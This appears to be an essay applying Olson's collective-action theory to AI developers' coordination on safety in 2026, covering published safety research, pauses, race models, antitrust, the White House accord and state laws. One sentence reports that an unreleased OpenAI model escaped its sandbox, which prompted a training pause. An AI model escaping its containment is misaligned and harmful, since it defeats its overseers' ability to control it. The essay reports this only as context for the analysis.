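A published method for testing or training a model more safely is almost perfectly nonrival. Amodei relies on this property in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

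Suppose a new safety test costs $10 million to develop and is worth $30 million to any company that uses it. Each company would gain $20 million by paying for it alone, so the developers are a privileged group in Olson's sense. Oliver and Marwell would add that having more developers makes it more likely that one of them will pay.

Each company may still wait for another to pay. If two companies decide at the same time and in the same way, the chance that at least one pays is 89%, and with five companies it is 75%. The calculation is the same as for the network connection that several computer users were each willing to buy. Two near-equal leaders are therefore slightly less likely to get the work done than one company that knows nobody else will do it, although a company that waits this year can still pay next year.

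Secrecy is a bigger complication. A company can keep a safety method to itself, so the method becomes a collective good only after someone publishes it. If publication helped four rivals improve their products and each took $3 million of business from the company that did the research, that company would make $20 million by keeping the method secret and $8 million by publishing it. It would do the research because it profits either way, but it would keep the method secret unless publishing brought at least $12 million in other benefits.

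Amodei describes one such benefit. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. In Olson's terms, the recruits are a selective incentive because they go to the company that contributed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates may cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The signal could then mislead other companies, but it would still reward Anthropic.

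Developers have shared a good deal of research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, now part of Google, published a way of training AI systems on people's judgments about which of two behaviours was better. Later versions became standard in training chatbots across the industry. But the method made chatbots more useful, so companies had commercial reasons to develop and adopt it. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models and published the results. This is better evidence of cooperation because neither company sold the tests.

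The industry also has an association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The founders and several philanthropists set up a research fund of just over $10 million. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This arrangement fits Olson's account of why firms join associations. Published research benefits companies whether or not they belong, but information that only members receive gives a company a reason to join, as the medical journal did for doctors.

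This record fits both Olson's view and that of his critics. Both expect the members with the most at stake to supply some of a good that is cheap relative to its value, but too little of it. A fund of $10 million is small for an industry in which investors were considering company values above $1 trillion, according to Basu's report on the White House agreement discussed below. The fund's size supports the prediction of a shortfall, but Chamberlin never disputed that prediction.

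If nothing else changed, the two views would predict different effects from the arrival of new developers. Olson's critics would expect the total amount of published safety research to hold steady or rise. A fall would support Olson and suggest that the commercial cost of helping competitors had made the good partly rival. In practice, companies' budgets and the apparent dangers have grown along with the number of developers, so a rise in the total would not show what effect the new entrants had.

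### Why mutual restraint needs nearly everyone

Companies can also reduce risk by developing new models more slowly. Everyone shares the reduction in risk, but one company's gain in market share is another's loss, and customers who leave a company that has paused go to one that has not. Restraint therefore resembles firms holding back output to raise prices. Olson thought that a single firm that refused to join such an effort could take most of the benefit from the rest.

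The condition based on Askell and colleagues' five factors shows why group size matters when a single holdout can make pausing a loss for the others. Suppose a six-month pause by every developer would be worth 10 to each of them. A company that pauses while any rival continues loses 5. A company that continues gains 8 if all its rivals pause and nothing if any of them also continues. A company should then pause if there is more than a 71% chance that all its rivals will. If the rivals decide independently, the company needs more confidence in each one as their number grows.

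| Rivals that must also pause | How likely each rival must be to pause |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 9 | 96% |

If continuing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, no amount of trust would be enough, because the company would do better by continuing regardless of what the others did. A large commercial reward for continuing alone turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

The leading AI developers can see most of what their rivals release, which makes them an intermediate group in Olson's theory, and he thought such groups might or might not succeed in cooperating. Olson later expected two large firms to reach the best outcome by bargaining. That gives some hope of an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI, but much less hope of one that also includes Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and several Chinese companies.

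Hardin, Oliver and Marwell would ask how few developers could slow the frontier by themselves. The leaders' rivals are only a few months behind, so the smallest group that could do so includes nearly all of them. If the two leaders were five years ahead, their restraint would be enough, however many other companies existed. The production function also accelerates, since the first company to slow down achieves little and the last achieves a great deal. Oliver and Marwell would expect the group to need a contract or some other way for the first company to bring the others along.

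The two views therefore agree about most of this case. Oliver and Marwell accept Olson's argument for rival goods, and both sides expect cooperation to be difficult when a good needs nearly every member to contribute. A failure to restrain development would not show which view is better.

### A race with more teams

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled the number of competitors directly in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 – s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 – e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

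Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just below s – Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s – Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 – e)s. It will accept defeat as long as s – Δ is no greater than (1 – e)s, so the most safety the leader can afford is

s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, a team that is 0.1 ahead can choose a safety level of only 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance of disaster. If e is 0.2, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.5.

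With n teams, the average capability gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1), which shrinks as more teams join. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster with full enmity. A high μ means teams differ greatly in capability, so cutting safety makes less difference to who wins.

| Teams | Chance of disaster when μ = 1 | Chance of disaster when μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 23% |
| 5 | 83% | 45% |
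| 10 | 91% | 65% |

This is the clearest support in the AI literature for the view that larger groups do worse. Inequality helps here, as it does in Olson's and Hardin's work. In their work, the largest member contributes because it gains the most from the good, whereas the leader in an AI race can prioritize safety because nobody is close behind.

Even within the model, adding a team can reduce the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to that capability divided by 1 + e(n – 1), again capped at 1. When e is 0.1 and μ is 1, the chance of disaster falls from 39% with two teams to 37.5% with three, because the winner of a larger race is usually more capable. The chance then rises to about 40% with five teams.

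Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This complicates the case for openness. Olson's intermediate group depends on members noticing who contributes, but companies that learn how close their rivals are may cut safety to stay ahead. If outside inspectors checked safety measures without revealing capabilities, companies could see who contributes but not how close their rivals are. This proposal is an inference from the two theories and appears in neither.

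The model's strongest assumption is that one team wins everything in a single race. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts varied the length of the race. They found that ignoring safety wins when a team can reach supremacy quickly, and that this harms society, but that private and common interests conflict only under certain combinations of risk and timing. Their main results were similar for two competitors and for several, so the length of the race matters more in their model than the number of competitors.

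The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has a plan to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams would usually be dangerous. The plan avoids this danger only if governments can keep everyone to the slower pace, because the extra competitors would then have no race to win by cutting safety.

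### What the companies did in 2026

Developers began 2026 without an agreement to slow down and still had no formal one by August, according to Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026). Some had slowed down anyway. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI also says that it stopped training and evaluating its strongest models in September to work on safety, and that this significantly hurt its competitive position, according to *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

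Staff at several leading developers had also pressed for coordination, signing an open letter that asked for the ability to pace development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's response that progress may at some point become so fast that the world needs to slow it. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Siddiqui (2026) adds in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was short of computing power at the time and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position gives up less by slowing down, so its willingness to pause is weaker evidence that it would make sacrifices for the common good.

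Amodei then proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, every leading developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they could check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third step was coordination with governments such as China's. This order makes sense in Olson's terms, because outside evaluators make a broken promise easier to notice.

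OpenAI promised to match the first step within a day, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would involve a sacrifice but thought it would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). This speed is what one would expect from a small group whose members watch each other closely. The step also required little of each company, since a company can admit evaluators without training its models any more slowly.

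A larger contribution came on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. The delay will last at least six weeks, until January at the earliest, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to help improve later ones. Yicai adds that the company is moving more than 100 extra people to safety work and will delay training again if it has not met its own standards by January.

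Six weeks may matter less than it seems to in a race whose leaders are a few months apart, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what the measures would achieve. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), by Dewi Gould and J Bostock, presents separate calculations using the same group's model of AI progress.

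| Measure | Lifland: delay to full automation of AI research | Lifland: delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Lifland gives a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they recur with every new model, but the effect is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates are based on the same forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

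An estimate of two to three days fits the accelerating production function, in which one developer's contribution gains very little time unless it leads others to contribute. The estimate would also fit Olson's view that a lone member of a group supplies far less than the group needs.

It is less clear why Anthropic contributed at all. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a very small lead would choose very little safety if it saw a rival's safe success as being as bad as a disaster, and Amodei says the leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Anthropic may have had a stronger unreleased model, or it may see a rival's safe success as much better than a disaster.

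Part of the delay's benefit is also private. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the delay was mainly to improve alignment (making a model act as its developers intend) and to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Those weights are among Anthropic's most valuable property. Like Portugal's campaign in Angola, the delay could serve both a member's own purposes and the common good.

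The cost of restraint is also uncertain. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that promises to slow down unsettled some startup customers. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's share price is weak evidence of long-term costs, but it gives no sign that investors expected the delay to be ruinous.

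OpenAI published its own proposals the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz mentions that they support shared safety standards but doesn't mention a matching delay. The announcement was only days old in early December, so rivals had had little time to respond. The case will look more like Oliver and Marwell's critical mass if several rivals also delay, and more like Olson's holdout problem if they use the time to catch up.

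### The time a domestic agreement could buy

Chinese developers limit what even a perfect agreement among US companies could achieve. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He later estimated that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. US companies could therefore give up their whole lead and still gain less time than he wanted, unless restrictions on selling advanced chips to China lengthened it.

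Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very low will take many years of slower development, so an international agreement is probably necessary. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He and Lifland disagree partly about p, the chance that the other side will cooperate, and partly about the payoffs, since Amodei thinks developers can make the risk very small without stopping and Lifland doubts it.

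### When the law forbids cooperation

Neither Olson nor his critics gave much attention to whether organizing would be legal. Competition law exists largely to stop small groups of firms from cooperating, since an agreement to produce less usually harms customers. A court may see an agreement to develop AI more slowly in much the same way.

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield had already examined proposals for cooperation among AI developers in *AI & Antitrust* (2021) and found that some could conflict with European competition law. Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support, and he asked the US government for a narrow waiver allowing competitors to discuss safety. Constantin points out that the European Union cannot grant a similar waiver because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Constantin adds that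 the EU's only comparable guidance on standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

Constantin adds that Amodei's plan would only require governments to permit these talks, not take part in them. Without an official present, companies could use the talks to raise prices or shut out newcomers.

Keeping the existing law also has a drawback. Oliver and Marwell's remedy for an accelerating good is an all-or-none contract. Among AI developers, a private contract of this kind is the arrangement most likely to attract a lawsuit. Companies can still act alone and hope that others follow, but they then bear the risk that the others won't, which the contract would have removed.

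Legal risk weakens any test of Olson's thesis in this industry. A small number of developers may be able to reach an agreement easily but avoid one on their lawyers' advice. Their failure to cooperate would then be weak evidence about the effect of group size.

### Promises without penalties

The US government brought the companies together without changing the law. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to four layers of control: safeguards on their models, an internal team to check those safeguards, an outside auditor and an independent committee of each company's board. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

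The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Amodei told reporters the accord was only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

Olson's theory implies mixed prospects for a promise of this kind. Six signatories are few enough to watch one another, and the auditors should help. But the accord has no penalty for a company that fails to act, and its controls do not require anyone to develop models more slowly. High compliance would therefore show that companies will share fairly undemanding precautions, but not that they will give up market share.

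The political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that companies should hold this role. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that a handful of unconstrained companies racing for market share and investment is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and notes that Amodei proposed slowing the race while his own company was winning it. Karpf's argument is a reason not to treat the developers as the whole group, since they could cooperate well for their own benefit and still leave everyone else worse off, as a successful cartel does.

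### Common rules and the fines behind them

A law can make a promise binding. A fine is what Olson calls a selective incentive, because it falls only on companies that disobey. The law also reduces each company's fear of being the only careful one, since its rivals face the same rule. Oliver's work on rewards and punishments suggests that fines suit this case well, because nearly every developer needs to comply and there are few to watch.

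New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), from the trade publication The Paypers. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. California's governor signed a similar law, SB 53, in September 2025.

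By Olson's definition, a selective incentive works only if it outweighs what a member saves by not contributing. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest developer the New York law covers. A fine of that size may be enough to make a company publish a document or report an incident, especially when a violation would also embarrass it. It could not make a company give up weeks of progress on a profitable model. The law does not require that, so widespread compliance would not show that such fines can produce restraint.

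Someone also has to get the law passed. A safety law is the kind of nonrival good Oliver and Marwell had in mind, because campaigning for it costs about the same however many people it protects. Olson would expect the public to be a latent group, in which each person gains too little to campaign, while a few companies and investors with large stakes lobby hard. His critics would expect a few unusually committed people or organizations to campaign on the public's behalf.

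TechCrunch reported in December 2025 that New York legislators had passed the bill in June, and that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling it back after lobbying by the technology industry. The version the legislature first passed allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation, ten times the final figure. The industry weakened the law, as Olson would predict, but failed to stop it. Wagner's account of politicians gives part of the reason: a legislator can win support by sponsoring a popular bill even if the people who like it never organize.

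The largest sums came from a few donors on each side. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours a single national framework over separate state laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the New York bill and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

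Opponents of state rules fit Olson's account of a small group with a great deal at stake. Anthropic's gift fits Oliver and Marwell's account of a large contributor that pays for something millions of others may use. But the gift fits Olson's account equally well if Anthropic expected to gain more than the $20 million it gave, for instance because new rules would make its rivals pay for precautions it already takes. Spending records do not show what each donor expected to gain, so they are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

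Developers also want different rules, as Stigler would expect of firms with unequal interests. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI asks for complementary national and international standards, and for common incident reports to support "better collective action". Each company may be willing to pay to influence a law they will all have to follow.

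A law could require more than safety frameworks and incident reports. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already require US companies to slow development, and that the system would take little time to set up. This would deal with American holdouts without a private agreement or an antitrust waiver. It would not cover Chinese developers, and the US and Chinese governments would then face much the same choice as two rival companies. They have taken one small step, an incident-reporting hotline that Amodei credits to the White House. Two is the smallest possible group, but each government would still need to know whether the other was keeping its word.
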